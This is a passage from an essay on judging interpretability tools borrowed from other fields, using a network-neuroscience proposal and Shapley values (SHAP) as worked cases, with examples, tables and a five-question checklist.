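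*A Path Already Walked* (2026) proposes importing methods from network neuroscience, which treats the brain as a graph of connected regions. Before calculating anything, a researcher must declare which components are the nodes, how to convert an effect into a connection, which prompts to use, which null model to compare with and which behaviour the graph should predict. The proposal lists eight hypotheses about transformers, each with a result that would refute it.

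One hypothesis is that transformers contain "rich clubs", groups of well-connected components that are also closely connected to one another. Let Φ(k) be the share of possible connections that exist among components with more than k connections. Well-connected components will often be linked by chance, so the measure is

Φ(k) / average Φ(k) in rewired graphs

where rewiring leaves each component with the same number of connections. Suppose ten attention heads have 36 of the 45 possible connections among them, so Φ is 0.8. If the rewired graphs average 0.78, the ratio is only 1.03, and the apparent club is mostly a result of how many connections each head has. The hypothesis fails if the ratio is not above 1, or if the club overlaps with the heads that matter in a separate test no more than chance would predict.

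The proposal includes no experiments on transformers, so nobody yet knows whether these methods are useful there. According to the proposal, the choice of threshold, prompts or null model could also change the answer. A ratio slightly above 1 would meet the stated criterion, so researchers should also decide beforehand how large a difference would count.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team takes a more practical approach and now judges its work by tests chosen to track safety goals. In the strictest version of this approach, a tool's assumptions do not matter if it is more useful for a task than the alternatives. Humphreys allows for this, since he accepts that scientists can treat some models purely as devices for prediction and control. But people learn whether a tool is useful only after building and testing it, and success on known cases does not show where the tool will stop working.

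### Five questions to ask in advance

These proposals overlap enough to combine into five questions:

| Question | What to settle before using the tool |
|---|---|
| Do the tool's assumptions hold in this network, and can anyone check? | List the assumptions and find a way to test each one without the tool |
| Is the question identifiable? | Look for a small example where two different answers fit all the evidence the tool can gather |
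| Is there a null model on which the tool should find nothing? | Choose the null model and decide what result would count as a failure |
| Can an intervention contradict the finding? | State what should change and what should stay the same |
| Does the finding predict anything that simpler methods do not? | Name the prediction and the best simple method to compare with |

The questions cover misspecification, non-identifiability and mismatches between what is measured and what is claimed, but estimation error still has to be handled with ordinary statistics. Answering "no" to one of them does not always rule a tool out. For example, someone who uses a sparse autoencoder only to suggest hypotheses about text does not need its entries to be identifiable.

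### A trial case: Shapley values

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP, a widely used set of methods that apply his formula to score how much each of a model's input features contributed to a particular output.

Let v(S) be what a group S earns by itself. A player's Shapley value is the average amount the player adds when n players join one at a time, taken over every possible order:

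φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every group S that does not include player i, and |S| is the number of players in S. With two players there are only two orders, so

φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

Suppose a credit model gives an applicant 10 points for a steady job, 20 for savings and another 30 for having both. The job adds 10 points if we count it first and 40 if we count it second, so its Shapley value is the average, 25. Savings add 20 or 50, which average 35. The two values add up to the applicant's 60 points. Shapley proved that this is the only formula that meets a few reasonable conditions, such as that the values add up to the total and that a contributor that never adds anything gets nothing.

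A player can stay at home, but a network needs a number for every input. Researchers therefore have to decide what an "absent" feature means. In the credit example, it meant having no job or no savings. Consider a model that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, and data in which the two features are always equal, with 0 and 1 equally common. For the input (1, 1), three common choices give different scores:

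| How to replace an absent feature | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set it to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average over all its usual values | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average over the values that occur with the known feature | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The last method gives x₂ half the credit even though the model ignores it. The other two avoid this, but they run the model on inputs such as (1, 0), which never occur in the data. In 2020, Dominik Janzing and colleagues defended averaging over all the usual values because it corresponds to intervening on the model's inputs. The same year, Hugh Chen and colleagues argued that the choice depends on whether the goal is to explain the model or the data.

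A further problem remains after that choice. Suppose two models each have one feature, and its five values are equally common:

| Feature value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of model A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Output of model B | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

When the feature's value is 3, both models output 3, and both have an average output of 2. The feature's score has to equal the difference, so it is 1 for both models. But raising the feature from 3 to 4 raises A's output and lowers B's, so we can't use the score to predict which way the output will change.

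In 2024 Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. It covers every method, including Shapley values and integrated gradients, that meets two conditions. The scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at a baseline, and the scores for a sum of two models must equal the sums of their separate scores. For model classes as varied as neural networks, such scores can be no better than random guessing for predicting how the output would respond to a change in a feature. The result also applies to finding features that a model relies on by mistake and to advising a rejected applicant what to change. They point out that running the model on changed inputs can work better once the question is stated precisely.

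Defenders of Shapley values can reply that these theorems concern the worst case. In a linear model, averaging over a feature's usual values gives

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

so anyone who knows the feature's average can recover its weight wᵢ and predict the effect of a change. A network that is nearly linear around typical inputs might also give informative scores, but the user would have to show that it is. Defenders can also say that Shapley values only divide up the difference between an output and a baseline. That claim is correct by construction. It is false confidence to read the scores as predictions of what would happen if a feature changed.

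Applying the list would have revealed both problems before anyone ran an experiment. Shapley's theory assumes that every group of players has a definite value, which is not true of input features until a researcher chooses a replacement for the absent ones. The two five-value models show that the effect of a change is not identifiable from the scores. A model known to ignore a feature makes a good null model, and the last method in the first table fails on it. A researcher can also easily intervene by changing a feature and running the model again. That intervention is itself the simpler method, so using Shapley values for this purpose is hard to justify.

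### Limits of the list

This trial is weak evidence for the list, because the problems with Shapley values were already well known. People who know how a transfer turned out can easily pick the assumption that mattered. In a fair test, researchers would answer the questions for a new tool, publish their answers, and later compare them with the results. *A Path Already Walked* comes close to this, because it set its criteria for failure before any of its proposed experiments.

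There are also few cases to learn from, and they are not independent. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders both look for directions in activation space, so both can fail if networks store something another way. Researchers may be less likely to publish failed transfers than successful ones.

Some of the questions are hard to answer early, such as whether activations are sums of a few fixed features. Researchers also change tools after borrowing them. Those who study single neurons, for example, now use much more than the inputs that activate a neuron most. A "no" for the original method may therefore not apply to the current one.

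A tool could also pass all five questions and still produce an explanation that nobody can follow. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) conjecture that the field can succeed only if people can understand the algorithms that networks learn.
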